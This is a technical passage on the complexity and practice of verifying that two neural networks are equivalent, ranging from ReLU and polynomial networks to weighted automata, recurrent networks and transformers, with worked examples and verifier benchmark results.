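Restricting the weights can also help. The polynomial-time test of Gegenfurtner and colleagues for two hidden layers is consistent with the hardness theorem because it requires generic weights and a first layer no wider than the input. The formula networks meet neither condition. Their weights are not generic, since pairs such as ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) bend at the same place, and they have more than four first-layer units for each input.

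### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Several papers on these problems also gave specific lower bounds on the running time, which are stronger than ruling out polynomial time. They assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, where n is the number of variables. (In k-SAT, each clause has at most k literals.)

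In October 2026 OpenAI proved that ETH is false, with a version of the proof for the proof checker Lean, and Anthropic then released its own proof. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. For every fixed k, it solves k-SAT with n variables and m clauses in time

(n + m)^(O(1)) · 2^(O(n·log log n / √(log n))).

The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, which contradicts ETH. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports a simpler 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

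The hardness results for equivalence rest on different assumptions, and only some are affected. In the table, d is the number of inputs, N is the size of the networks, f is any function, and o(d) is an exponent that grows more slowly than d.

| Claim about equivalence | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| No polynomial-time test for two or more hidden layers | P ≠ NP | unaffected |
| No short proofs for all equal pairs | NP ≠ coNP | unaffected |
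| No algorithm with running time f(d)·N^c for two or more hidden layers | FPT ≠ W[1] | unaffected |
| No algorithm with running time 2^(o(d)) | ETH | no longer supported |
| No algorithm with running time f(d)·N^(o(d)) | ETH | no longer supported |
| For one input and L layers, no algorithm with running time f(L)·N^(o(L)) | ETH | no longer supported |

Stargalla and colleagues stated the 2^(o(d)) bound for deciding whether a network has more than one linear piece. Their proof uses the same formula networks, so it applied to equivalence too. The last two bounds are from Froese and colleagues, who concluded from them that listing all the regions is essentially the best possible method, but that conclusion now lacks its main support.

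ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], which in turn implies P ≠ NP. Refuting ETH removes one reason to believe the two weaker statements, but it does not refute them or the lower bounds. As Computational Complexity points out, the consequences of a false hypothesis can still be true. For example, nobody has derived from the new algorithm a way to find cliques of size k in n-node graphs in time f(k)·n^(o(k)). Assuming directly that no such method exists is enough to recover the f(d)·N^(o(d)) bound, because the reduction from Multicolored Clique uses only one input per colour.

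The new algorithm is faster in theory for the formula networks, since an auditor can read the formula from the weights and run the algorithm on it. For other networks, the auditor would first have to translate the comparison into k-SAT. Binary arithmetic needs a variable for every intermediate bit, so a single unit that adds 1,000 products of 8-bit numbers can take tens of thousands of variables. Computational Complexity describes the same obstacle for Subset Sum and the Traveling Salesman problem, where the translation to 3-SAT adds so many variables that the new algorithm brings no improvement.

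Even for k-SAT, the gain appears only at impractical sizes. If we set the hidden constants to 1 and use base-2 logarithms, the exponent at n = 65,536 is n, so the algorithm is no faster than trying all assignments. The exponent falls to n/2 only at n = 2²⁵⁶. Practical verifiers save time by ruling out many activation patterns at once, and the new algorithm does not speed that up.

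## Running an equivalence verifier, and allowing a tolerance

Despite the worst-case hardness, exact solvers settle many small pairs of networks in seconds or minutes. To use one, an auditor follows five steps:

1. Choose the property, which is exact equivalence for a rewritten network and usually ε-equivalence or top-1 equivalence after pruning or quantization.
2. Choose the input box, meaning a lower and an upper limit for each input. It may cover the whole operating range or only the surroundings of one test input.
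3. Encode both networks, together with the negation of the property.
4. Run the verifier with a time limit.
5. Read the result, which is a proof, a counterexample or a timeout.

A proof covers only the stated box and assumes exact arithmetic. *Revisiting Differential Verification* notes that no available equivalence verifier has a principled argument that rounding cannot invalidate its proofs. Counterexamples can also be wrong, so the auditor should run both networks on any that a verifier returns. In that paper's experiments, the verifier Marabou returned 13 counterexamples for pairs that every other tool had proved equivalent. A timeout leaves the question open, although a verifier that splits the box can report what share of it has been verified.

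Until recently, auditors had to build the difference network themselves, because the standard query format was designed for one network at a time. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) extends the format and gives it a precise mathematical meaning. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports that a query can now declare several networks, and that most competing tools could read most of the new queries.

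The following pair is small enough to check with every method below:

f(x) = ReLU(1.1x) + ReLU(−1.1x)

g(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Here g is f with its weights rounded to whole numbers. The box is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and ε = 0.15. Since f(x) = 1.1|x| and g(x) = |x|, the outputs differ by at most 0.1, so the correct answer is "proved".

### Encoding both networks for a solver

An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") decides whether a list of conditions on numbers, joined by "and" and "or", has a solution. Eleftheriadis and colleagues give each hidden unit two variables, z for its weighted sum and h for its output. The first unit of f becomes

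z = 1.1x and [(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z < 0 and h = 0)].

The other three units have similar conditions. The auditor adds the limits on x, the two output sums and the negated property, which is "f − g > 0.15 or g − f > 0.15". The negated property would be f ≠ g for exact equivalence, and for top-1 equivalence it would be that the two networks choose different classes.

The solver sets some units to on and others to off, checks whether the remaining linear conditions contradict each other, and backtracks when they do. If every combination leads to a contradiction, the networks are ε-equivalent on the box. Otherwise the solution contains an input where they differ by more than ε. Most SMT solvers cannot handle exponentials, so Eleftheriadis and colleagues replace tanh with an approximation made of three straight pieces. They report that their encoding does not scale to networks of the size normally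 used for recognizing handwritten digits.

A mixed-integer solver replaces each "or" with a variable a that must be 0 or 1. For the first unit of f, the conditions are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 1.1a, h ≤ z + 1.1(1 − a),

where 1.1 is the largest absolute value that z can have on the box. Setting a = 1 forces h = z, and a = 0 forces h = 0. The solver then maximizes f − g and g − f, and finds 0.1 and 0. Along the way it lets a take fractional values, which turns the problem into a linear program and gives a quick bound. Where the bound is too loose, it tries a = 0 and a = 1 separately. A unit whose weighted sum cannot change sign on the box needs no such variable, which is one reason why small boxes are easier.

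### Pushing sets of inputs through both networks

Geometric path enumeration, which Teuber and colleagues extended to two networks, sends a whole set of inputs through a network at once. It stores each set as all points c + Gα, where c is a centre, the columns of G are directions and the coefficients α satisfy linear inequalities. A layer's weighted sums change only c and G. When a ReLU unit is on for part of the set and off for the rest, the algorithm splits the set in two by adding an inequality to each part.

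In the example, the algorithm sends the interval from −1 to 1 into f. The first unit cuts it at 0. On the part from 0 to 1, f outputs 1.1x. The algorithm then sends only this part into g, which outputs x without cutting it further. Both outputs are linear functions of the same x, so a linear program finds their largest difference, 0.1. The algorithm handles the part from −1 to 0 the same way.

The number of parts can grow exponentially with the number of units. Similar networks also cause a numerical problem, because a unit and its slightly rounded copy cut the set in almost the same place and leave a thin sliver between the cuts. Linear-programming software can wrongly report such a sliver as empty, so Teuber and colleagues use exact fractions to confirm that a part is empty before they discard it.

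The exact version took 54,390 seconds on nine test pairs. A faster version encloses the outputs of some units in a slightly larger set and cuts only when this enclosure is too loose to prove the property. With a rule for predicting how many cuts a part will need, it took 1,553 seconds.

### Bounding the difference neuron by neuron

The simplest way to bound a network's output is to compute an interval for every unit. Both units of f lie between 0 and 1.1 and both units of g lie between 0 and 1, so f is between 0 and 2.2 and g is between 0 and 2. Subtracting these intervals gives

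−2 ≤ f − g ≤ 2.2.

This bound is useless because it allows f and g to receive different inputs.

Differential verification bounds the differences between matching units instead. The weighted sums of the first units differ by 1.1x − x = 0.1x, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the outputs of these units also differ by at most 0.1. The same holds for the second units, and therefore

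−0.2 ≤ f − g ≤ 0.2.

The new interval is about ten times narrower but still too wide to prove 0.15-equivalence, so the verifier splits the box at 0. For x between 0 and 1, the second unit is off in both networks and contributes nothing to the difference. The first units differ by between 0 and 0.1, so f − g is also between 0 and 0.1. The other half is a mirror image, so one split completes the proof. With separate intervals for f and g, the auditor would have to cut the box into 40 equal pieces. If each of five inputs needed 40 pieces, there would be about 100 million boxes.

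The same calculation works for any number of layers. Let h be the outputs of one layer in f, and let e be the bounds on how far they are from the matching outputs in g. If f and g have weights W and W′ and biases b and b′ in the next layer, the weighted sums there differ by

(W − W′)h + W′e + (b − b′).

The first term is the new error from changed weights, and the second is the error carried over from earlier layers. If all weights and biases are identical, every term is zero and the method proves exact equivalence. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives an example in which the direct bound is zero but separate bounds leave a wide interval.

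The method depends on matching the right units. If g listed its two units in the opposite order, the first weighted sums would differ by 2.1x, and the final bound would be no better than the separate one. An auditor should therefore undo any known reordering or rescaling before running a differential verifier.

Intervals also ignore how the units depend on the input. VeryDiff, the tool presented in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, uses zonotopes, which describe each value as a linear function of the inputs plus error terms. Separate zonotopes for the two networks still bound the difference loosely. For the first units in the example, they give a range of −0.55 to 0.6, because each network has its own error term and the two do not cancel. VeryDiff computes a third zonotope for the difference itself, which narrows the range to −0.1 to 0.1.

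A rough bound doesn't require a verifier. *On the impact of the parametrization of deep convolutional neural networks* (2025) derives a formula that multiplies the weight change in each layer by the norms of the other layers, where a layer's norm is the largest sum of absolute weights entering one unit. In the example, the formula gives 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. But in a network with five layers of norm 10, it can multiply a change in the first layer by 10,000.

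### How much verifiers can prove

The speed of the early tools depended on the networks being compared. Teuber and colleagues tested their path-enumeration tool against an earlier mixed-integer encoding on five-input networks from ACAS Xu, a system that advises pilots how to avoid collisions. For a retrained copy and ε = 0.05, path enumeration took 167 seconds, while the mixed-integer solver reached the three-hour limit. On a pair of digit classifiers with 64 inputs, the mixed-integer solver proved top-1 equivalence in 4 seconds, while path enumeration took 95 seconds. ReluDiff, an early differential verifier, was quick when the second network differed only by truncated weights, which changed by about 0.0001 on average. It was slow or timed out when retraining had changed the weights by 0.48 on average.

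The next table shows VeryDiff's results on pairs where the second network is a pruned version of the first. The last column gives the number of proofs found by running α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier for single networks, on the difference network.

| Second network | Property | Queries | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided | Proved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 5–30% of units pruned | ε = 0.05 | 306 | 150 | 153 | 3 | 121 |
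| Digits, two layers of 100 units, 5% pruned | ε = 1 | 701 | 352 | 62 | 287 | 175 |
| Digits, up to three layers of 1,024 units, 21% or 51% of weights pruned, then retrained | ε = 1 | 3,200 | 484 | 310 | 2,406 | not tested |
| Particle jets, 10–50% of units pruned, then retrained | top-1 at high confidence | 1,600 | 77 | 1,427 | 96 | 18 |

Each query ran on one processor core for at most two minutes, or ten minutes for the particle-jet queries. The digit classifiers have 784 inputs, and their boxes are small. In each box, either every pixel may change by up to 6 brightness levels from a given image, or up to 24 chosen pixels may take any value. A proof for one box does not cover images outside it. The particle-jet boxes are much larger, up to three standard deviations in each of 16 inputs, but those networks have at most 160 hidden units.

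The four rows suggest that size is only one difficulty. VeryDiff decided almost every ACAS Xu query but only a quarter of those in the third row, where the networks are larger and retraining has changed the weights. On the large particle-jet boxes, most pairs were different. On the digit networks, α,β-CROWN found 110 counterexamples and VeryDiff found 62, probably because α,β-CROWN begins by searching for inputs that violate the property. An auditor can run such a search first and spend the remaining time trying to prove equivalence.

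### Why tight difference bounds do not help with top-1 equivalence

Difference bounds took time to compute and did not help VeryDiff on the digit networks with 5% of units pruned, where it decided 938 of 1,199 top-1 queries with the bounds and 969 without them.

Suppose the bounds guarantee that a class's lead over its rivals changes by at most 0.1 between the two networks. If two classes tie in the first network, either could trail by 0.1 in the second, so the bounds cannot rule out a change of class. *Revisiting Differential Verification* therefore requires agreement only where the reference network is confident. If softmax gives a class at least 90%, its score exceeds every other score by at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. A change of 0.1 still leaves a lead of at least about 2.1. Since ε-equivalence limits the change in a lead to 2ε, any ε below 1.09 guarantees the same class on these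 inputs.

VeryDiff compared one particle-jet network, with two layers of 20 units, against a copy that had been pruned by 10% and retrained for one epoch. In 300 seconds, it proved that the two agree wherever the reference network is at least 90% confident. Without difference bounds, it had certified only 19% of the input box after ten minutes. Such a proof doesn't cover inputs on which the reference network is less confident, so a developer could hide a change there.

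### Quantized and pruned networks

The example rounds only the weights. Many quantized networks also round each unit's output to a grid and clamp it, replacing values outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. For 8-bit outputs with a step of 1/16, the range is −8 to 7.9375. Rounding causes an error of at most 1/32 within this range, but clamping can cause a larger one, such as turning 9 into 7.9375. Rounding also makes the output jump as the input changes, so methods that handle only ReLU networks do not cover these networks.

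Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, bound the error from rounding and clamping in one step. On ACAS Xu networks with the two smallest input regions, their bounds on the quantization error were on average 70–85% narrower than those from a method in the earlier tool QEBVerif, and took 65–80% less time to compute. The gain varied with the number of bits, and the older method gave tighter bounds on larger regions.

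Pruning creates a different difficulty, because a deleted unit has no counterpart in the pruned network. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) puts the unit back with its output fixed at 0. The difference between the two networks at that unit is then the original unit's output, and the calculation continues as before.

Li and colleagues also relax the guarantee from every input in the box to at least a given share of them. In one of their examples, x is uniform between −1 and 1, and the difference between two networks lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40. A standard probability inequality shows that the difference is between −0.5 and 0.5 for at least 13.9% of inputs, and their method raises this to 23.6%. Both figures are valid but very conservative, because the upper limit never exceeds 0.43 and the lower limit is at least −0.5 whenever x ≥ −0.556, which covers 77.8% of the interval. A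 guarantee about a share of inputs may be enough for random failures, but it cannot rule out a backdoor in the remaining inputs.

If the original network has already been verified, a verifier may be able to reuse the proof for a compressed copy. *MUC-G4* (2025) checks whether the contradictory combinations of active and inactive units found in the original are still contradictory in the copy. This worked more often for quantized networks than for pruned ones, because pruning changes the activation patterns more. The method was still slow overall, largely because it used an ordinary linear-programming solver.

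Verifiers can also split on the sign of the difference between two matching weighted sums, instead of on the inputs. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* to compare two runs of one network on similar inputs. On 817 problems, it outperformed splitting on individual units. The same method settles the example above. If 0.1x is positive, the first units differ by between 0 and 0.1 and the second units by between −0.1 and 0, so the total difference stays within 0.1. The negative case is symmetric.

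### A tolerance does not make ReLU networks easier

Checking equivalence remains hard in the worst case however large the tolerance ε is. This follows from the networks built from Boolean formulas. For a formula with n variables, such a network is zero everywhere if the formula is unsatisfiable and otherwise reaches 1/(n + 1). If its output is multiplied by 2ε(n + 1), the new network reaches 2ε whenever the formula is satisfiable, so it is ε-equivalent to the zero network exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. This works for every ε, so even distinguishing a largest difference of zero from one of a million is coNP-hard.

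Top-1 equivalence is hard for a similar reason. Suppose one classifier outputs the scores (0, 0), another outputs (0, F), where F is the formula network, and ties go to the first class. The second classifier can choose class 2 only if the formula is satisfiable. Violations of either property still have short proofs, so both problems are coNP-complete, like exact equivalence. Agreement above a confidence threshold is also coNP-hard, but the usual argument for short proofs fails because a linear program cannot include softmax.

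### A tolerance makes polynomial networks much harder

For polynomial networks, a random point modulo a large prime is enough to test exact equality. Once the auditor allows a tolerance, the question becomes whether

ε − (f − g) and ε + (f − g)

are both nonnegative at every point of the box. A random point cannot settle this, and neither can arithmetic modulo a prime, which has no notion of "at most".

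Deciding ε-equivalence is coNP-hard even for networks with one layer of squaring units. Take a graph and give each node i an input xᵢ between −1 and 1. For each edge between nodes i and j, add a unit that computes (xᵢ − xⱼ)²/4, and let S be the sum of these units. When all inputs are −1 or 1, they divide the nodes into two groups, and S counts the edges between the groups. S is convex, so its maximum over all allowed inputs occurs at such a division. Since S is never negative, it is (k/2)-equivalent to the constant k/2 exactly when no division cuts more than k edges. Deciding whether some division does cut more than k edges is the NP-hard problem Max-Cut, so deciding equivalence is coNP-hard.

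For a triangle, the best division cuts two of the three edges, so the maximum of S is 2. An auditor can prove a slightly weaker bound without trying the corners:

9/4 − S = ¾(1 − x₁²) + ¾(1 − x₂²) + ¾(1 − x₃²) + ¼(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)².

Every term on the right is nonnegative on the box, so S is at most 2.25. Semidefinite programming can find such identities automatically. In 1995, Michel Goemans and David Williamson showed that for Max-Cut the bound it gives is never more than about 14% too high. *OpenAI Math Collection* includes a proof from September 2026 that approximating Max-Cut within any fixed factor better than theirs is NP-hard. For these graph networks, an auditor can certify a tolerance at most about 14% larger than necessary, but no polynomial-time method can guarantee a noticeably smaller margin unless P = NP.

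### When one point is already difficult

In a deep polynomial network, checking the tolerance can be hard even at a single input. Thirty squaring layers can produce integers that fill gigabytes, and the auditor must determine whether f − g − ε is positive. Theorists call this PosSLP, the problem of deciding whether an arithmetic circuit with integer constants and no variables computes a positive number. No polynomial-time algorithm for it is known. The remainder modulo a prime shows whether a number is zero, with a small probability of error, but it doesn't show the sign, since 100 and −1 have the same remainder modulo 101.

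In practice, approximate arithmetic is often enough to tell whether the difference exceeds ε. Suppose that all inputs lie between −1 and 1 and that the absolute values of the weights into each unit, including its bias, add up to at most 1. Then every intermediate value stays between −1 and 1, and squaring at most roughly doubles an error. After thirty layers, 100-bit arithmetic still gives the difference to within 10⁻¹⁵, so the result is in doubt only if the difference is about that close to ε. In that case, the auditor can certify a slightly larger tolerance. Without such limits on the weights, errors can grow much faster.

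PosSLP also explains why a violation of ε-equivalence may have no short proof for deep polynomial networks. Every violating input may need exponentially many digits, and even if one is short, the auditor must still determine a sign to check that the outputs differ by more than ε. For ReLU networks, linear programming finds a violating input with few digits.

The logical form of a question puts an upper limit on its difficulty. "For all inputs in the box, the outputs differ by at most ε" is a sentence about real numbers that uses only "for all" quantifiers. A developer may ask a harder question, such as whether some choice of weights makes a smaller network agree with the audited one to within ε on the whole box. This question has the form "there exist weights such that for all inputs", which logicians call existential–universal. *Beyond the Existential Theory of the Reals* (Schaefer and Štefankovič,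 2022) shows that the complexity classes built on such sentences stay the same when the variables have bounded ranges, so restricting weights and inputs to a box does not make the general problem easier.

Theorists already knew that an algorithm can decide these sentences with polynomial memory, though it may take exponential time. *OpenAI Math Collection* lists an October 2026 result that places existential–universal sentences in the counting hierarchy. The first level of this hierarchy above P is PP, which contains questions such as whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula. Each further level is PP with the added ability to get answers to questions from the level below in a single step. Wikipedia's *Counting hierarchy* notes that polynomial memory is enough for every level. Eric Allender and colleagues placed PosSLP in the same hierarchy in 2006.

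The new result also covers ε-equivalence of two given polynomial networks, which is the special case with no weights left to choose. It applies to deep networks too, because a sentence can encode each squaring unit with its own variable and one short equation. This changes little in practice for an auditor, since the counting hierarchy contains NP and coNP, and membership in it does not provide a fast algorithm.

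## Comparing models that read sequences of any length

The checks described so far compare networks with a fixed number of inputs. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates an internal state, so the same weights can process a sequence of any length. Two such models are equal if they give the same output on every word, meaning every finite sequence of symbols from a fixed alphabet. Since there are infinitely many words, an auditor needs an argument that covers all lengths at once. Whether an algorithm can find such an argument depends mainly on how the models update their states.

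### Linear recurrent models

A weighted automaton is a model whose state is a row vector h and which has one matrix M(a) for each symbol a. When it reads the symbol a, it replaces h with h·M(a). Its output is a fixed weighted sum of the entries of h, and the number of entries is called its number of states.

Here are two models with two states each that read a binary number from left to right and output its value.

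- The first stores (1, v), where v is the value so far. Reading 0 changes v to 2v, and reading 1 changes it to 2v + 1. The matrix for 1 therefore has rows (1, 1) and (0, 2). The output is v.
- The second stores (c, u) and starts at (1, 1). Reading 0 changes u to 2u − c, reading 1 changes it to 2u, and c stays 1. The output is u − c.

An algorithm that goes back to Marcel-Paul Schützenberger (1961) and Wen-Guey Tzeng (1992) decides whether they are equal:

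1. Join the two states into one vector, and subtract the second output from the first. This gives the difference network.
2. Keep the joint state for the empty word.
3. Extend each kept word by each symbol. Keep the new state if it is not a linear combination of the states already kept.
4. Stop when there is nothing new to keep. The models are equal exactly when the difference is zero at every kept state.

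In the example, the joint state is (1, v, c, u) and the difference is v − u + c.

| Word | Joint state | Kept? | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | (1, 0, 1, 1) | yes | 0 |
| 0 | (1, 0, 1, 1) | no, same as the first | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 1, 1, 2) | yes | 0 |
| 10 | (1, 2, 1, 3) | no, 2 × third row − first | 0 |
| 11 | (1, 3, 1, 4) | no, 3 × third row − 2 × first | 0 |

Checking these five words is enough to prove that the models agree on binary numbers of any length. Every one-symbol extension of a kept state is a linear combination of kept states. Because the updates are linear, every state the models can reach is also such a combination. The difference between the models' outputs is zero at the kept states, so it is zero at every reachable state.

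Now suppose a programming error makes the second model replace (c, u) with (u, 2u) when it reads 1. The two models still agree on every word with at most one 1, including the binary forms of all powers of two. But on 11 the joint state is (1, 3, 2, 4) and the outputs differ by 1, so the algorithm rejects the pair and returns 11 as a counterexample.

Joint states have n₁ + n₂ entries, so the algorithm can keep at most n₁ + n₂ of them. Kiefer (2020) shows in *Notes on Equivalence and Minimization of Weighted Automata* that the algorithm takes time proportional to the alphabet size times (n₁ + n₂)³. Unequal models always differ on some word of at most n₁ + n₂ − 1 symbols, so a developer cannot make them differ only on longer words. For two models with 1,000 states each and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the check takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations. The auditor needs the weights, because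 a model with 31 states can output 1 on a single 30-symbol password and 0 on every other word, and queries alone are unlikely to find that password.

Linear models also have a standard form. Kiefer shows how to reduce a model to the smallest equivalent one, and proves that two smallest models are equivalent exactly when an invertible matrix converts one into the other. An auditor can choose a single version by describing each state by the outputs that follow from it. The auditor goes through possible continuations in order of length and keeps those whose outputs are not linear combinations of earlier ones. Both correct models above then have the state (v, 2v + 1), which lists the current output and the output after one more 1.

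### Random tests when order matters

Kiefer, Murawski and colleagues (2013), in *On the Complexity of Equivalence and Minimisation for Q-weighted Automata*, reduce the same problem to polynomial identity testing. They introduce a variable for each symbol at each position, so each word becomes a product of variables. The coefficient of that product in the polynomial is the difference between the models' outputs on the word.

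To evaluate this polynomial at a random point, the auditor draws a random number for each symbol at each position, multiplies each symbol's matrix by its number, and applies the sum of these matrices to the joint state. For the faulty pair, suppose the numbers drawn for 0 and 1 are 3 and 5 at the first position and 2 and 7 at the second. The difference after two steps is 5 × 7 × 1 = 35, because the models disagree on only one two-symbol word, 11.

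With 1,000 states per model, the degree is at most 1,999, so a test modulo 2⁶¹ − 1 has a probability below 10⁻¹⁵ of missing a difference that is nonzero modulo that number. Each step uses every nonzero matrix entry once, so the test is fast for sparse matrices. It outperformed the deterministic algorithms on a set of benchmarks. The auditor can also store the intermediate vectors and use them to recover a counterexample symbol by symbol.

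Assigning each symbol a single number would not be enough, because 01 and 10 would give the same product, and a difference of +1 on one could cancel a difference of −1 on the other. Algebraists describe words as products of non-commuting variables, for which xy − yx is not zero, and an identity test can substitute matrices for these variables. Arvind, Joglekar and colleagues (2019), in *Randomized Polynomial-Time Identity Testing for Noncommutative Circuits*, recall a classical theorem that every nonzero expression of degree at most 2d − 1 is nonzero for some d × d matrices, so substituting random matrices of that size gives a nonzero result with high probability.

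Lakhani and Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *Hitting point for sparse noncommutative polynomials*, go further and construct a single set of s × s matrices that detects every nonzero expression with at most s terms, whatever its degree. For two variables and s = 2, their matrix for x has rows (1, 1) and (0, 3), and their matrix for y has rows (1, 2) and (0, 3). Multiplying by these matrices turns a word into a number in base 3, just as the first model above does in base 2. Starting from (1, 1), the word xy leads to (1, 14) and yx to (1, 16). Every word gets its own number, so the terms cannot cancel. However, two recurrent models usually differ on far too many words for this method.

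Fixing the order of multiplication makes deterministic testing easier. Arvind and colleagues note that Ran Raz and Amir Shpilka found a deterministic polynomial-time test for non-commutative branching programs, which resemble weighted automata with different matrices at each position. *Homomorphism Indistinguishability, Multiplicity Automata Equivalence, and Polynomial Identity Testing* (Černý and Seppelt, 2025) shows that comparing weighted automata is exactly as hard as deciding whether an integer matrix is singular, which parallel computers can do very quickly.

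Their proof sums the squared differences between the two models' outputs on all words shorter than the total number of states. This sum is zero exactly when the models are equal, and it can be computed with matrix products, without listing the words. For the faulty pair the sum is 19, of which the word 11 contributes 1 and words of three symbols contribute 18.

Models that read trees, such as the parse tree of a sentence, differ from sequence models because they multiply the states of two branches together. They can therefore square a number at every level, as a deep squaring network does. Černý and Seppelt point out that comparing such models is as hard as identity testing for ordinary arithmetic circuits.

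### Which state-space and attention layers qualify

A linear state-space layer updates its state h to Ah + Bx, where x is the vector for the current token, and outputs Ch. Appending a constant 1 to the state turns the layer into a weighted automaton. If the layer sits inside a larger network and x can be any real vector, the auditor can compare the two layers' matrices CAᵏB for k from 0 to n₁ + n₂ − 1. If both layers start from a zero state, they compute the same function exactly when all these matrices match.

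Linear attention, which omits the softmax, adds up products of keys and values and multiplies the total by the current query. If these vectors depend only on the token, each output coordinate needs a weighted automaton with D + 2 states for queries of length D, or 66 states when D = 64. Some versions divide the result by a second sum of the same kind, so the two models compute f₁/g₁ and f₂/g₂. As with activations that divide, the auditor can then test whether f₁g₂ − f₂g₁ is zero, provided that the denominators never are. Kiefer shows that the product of two weighted automata is also a weighted automaton. Each product here has 66² = 4,356 states, so their difference has 8,712.

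Gates let the input control the update. If they depend only on the current token, the model still has one matrix per token and remains a weighted automaton. A gate in a second layer usually depends on the whole preceding text. For example, if the first layer counts symbols and the second multiplies its state by the count, the state is k! after k symbols. A weighted automaton cannot produce this output, because its outputs grow at most exponentially with length. Michael Benedikt and colleagues showed in 2017 that equality remains decidable when updates are arbitrary polynomials, but the running time can be astronomical.

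Checking equivalence within a tolerance ε is harder still. The problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every model. For example, some weighted automata output probabilities, and such an automaton is ε-equivalent to the constant 0 at ε = ½ exactly when it gives no word a probability above ½. Whether such a word exists is undecidable. Kiefer and colleagues note that it is also undecidable whether one weighted automaton's output is always at least as large as another's.

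### Recurrent ReLU networks

Even exact equivalence is undecidable for models with ReLU units in the recurrent layer. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) proves this for language models with a single recurrent layer and a one-letter alphabet. At each step, the model assigns one score to the letter and one to ending the text, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

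The proof uses a recurrent network that simulates a Turing machine, an idealized computer with an unlimited tape. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag had shown how to store the tape in the digits of the network's state. Two units in the network differ by 1 at the step when the machine halts and are equal at every other step. Chen and colleagues use this difference as the score for ending the text and set the letter's score to 0.

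If the machine never halts, both probabilities are always ½, the same as in a network whose weights are all zero. If it halts, the probability of ending rises to about 0.73 at that step. Any method for checking whether the two networks are equal could therefore be used to decide whether the machine halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

An auditor can still confirm that two networks differ by trying longer and longer words, but no computable formula gives an upper limit on how long this takes. For example, one Turing machine with five states halts after 47,176,870 steps, so the corresponding network would agree with the all-zero network for more than 47 million symbols before differing.

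Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove that it is also undecidable whether a recurrent ReLU network and a weighted automaton, a simpler model, compute the same function. Researchers who extract such an automaton to explain a network therefore have no general way to verify that the automaton matches the network exactly.

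Marzouk and de la Higuera also show that an algorithm can approximate the largest difference between the probabilities two models assign to a text, provided that each model's probabilities for all finite texts add up to 1. One such algorithm lists texts until the rest have a total probability below ε in each model, so the two probabilities of any remaining text differ by less than ε. Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can determine for every model whether it meets the condition. We would also learn little about safety from the largest difference, because almost any long prompt has a tiny probability, and the models could respond to it in completely different ways.

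### Applying one small network repeatedly

*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows that the recurrent network can be very narrow. Its ReLU network has four units per layer and repeatedly takes its own output as input. The network's state is four numbers between 0 and 1. The first two hold the tape and the state of a Turing machine, the third is working memory, and the fourth is a warning flag.

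As in the narrow networks discussed earlier, the tape uses only the base-4 digits 1 and 3. Before each simulated step, the network multiplies a stored number by 4 and applies

err(z) = ReLU(3 − z − ReLU(5 − 2z − ReLU(2 − z + ReLU(1 − z)))),

which is zero for z between 1 and 2 or between 3 and 4 and positive elsewhere in the range. For the number 0.6, z is 2.4, so the leading digit is 2 and err(z) = 0.4. The flag rises to at least 0.4 and never falls again, so a start with an invalid digit cannot pass for a successful computation.

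Bournez and colleagues study reachability, here the question of whether some starting state in a given region ever leads to a target region. This is undecidable if the number of steps is unlimited. If there is a limit, the difficulty depends on whether it is written in unary or binary. A limit of a million steps takes a million marks in unary but only 20 digits in binary. Reachability is NP-complete with a unary limit and NEXP-complete with a binary one, where NEXP is the exponential-time counterpart of NP. No polynomial-time algorithm exists for the binary case, even if P = NP.

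We can turn reachability into equivalence by adding an output that is 1 when the stored machine state is the halting state and 0 for any other state. A ReLU network can compute this output because gaps separate the codes for different states. From a fixed valid start, the output equals the constant 0 at every step exactly when the machine never halts, so equivalence is undecidable for iterated networks too.

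The conversion is even simpler for models that accept or reject words. Such a model accepts no words exactly when it is equivalent to the model that rejects every word, so any proof that this emptiness question is hard also applies to equivalence.

### Transformers

For transformers, the answer depends on the attention mechanism and the precision of the arithmetic. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study encoders, which are transformers that read a whole word and return one result. They prove that it is undecidable whether an encoder accepts at least one word if attention goes only to the highest-scoring positions and the encoder receives each position's number i along with the sum 1 + 2 + … + i. The problem remains undecidable even if the number of bits used in the arithmetic grows only with the logarithm of the word's length.

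A limit on length makes the problem decidable, with the same pattern as for iterated networks.

| Question | Unary limit | Binary limit | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an iterated ReLU network of width 4 reach a target region? | NP-complete | NEXP-complete | undecidable |
| Does an encoder of this kind accept any word? | NP-complete | NEXP-complete | undecidable |

Fixing the number of bits also makes the problem decidable, even for words of any length. Position information must then eventually repeat, and attention cannot spread over arbitrarily many positions. For instance, with eight bits after the binary point, equal attention to 1,000 positions gives each a weight of 0.001, which rounds to zero. Sälzer and colleagues prove that the problem is still NEXP-hard when the position information is otherwise unrestricted.

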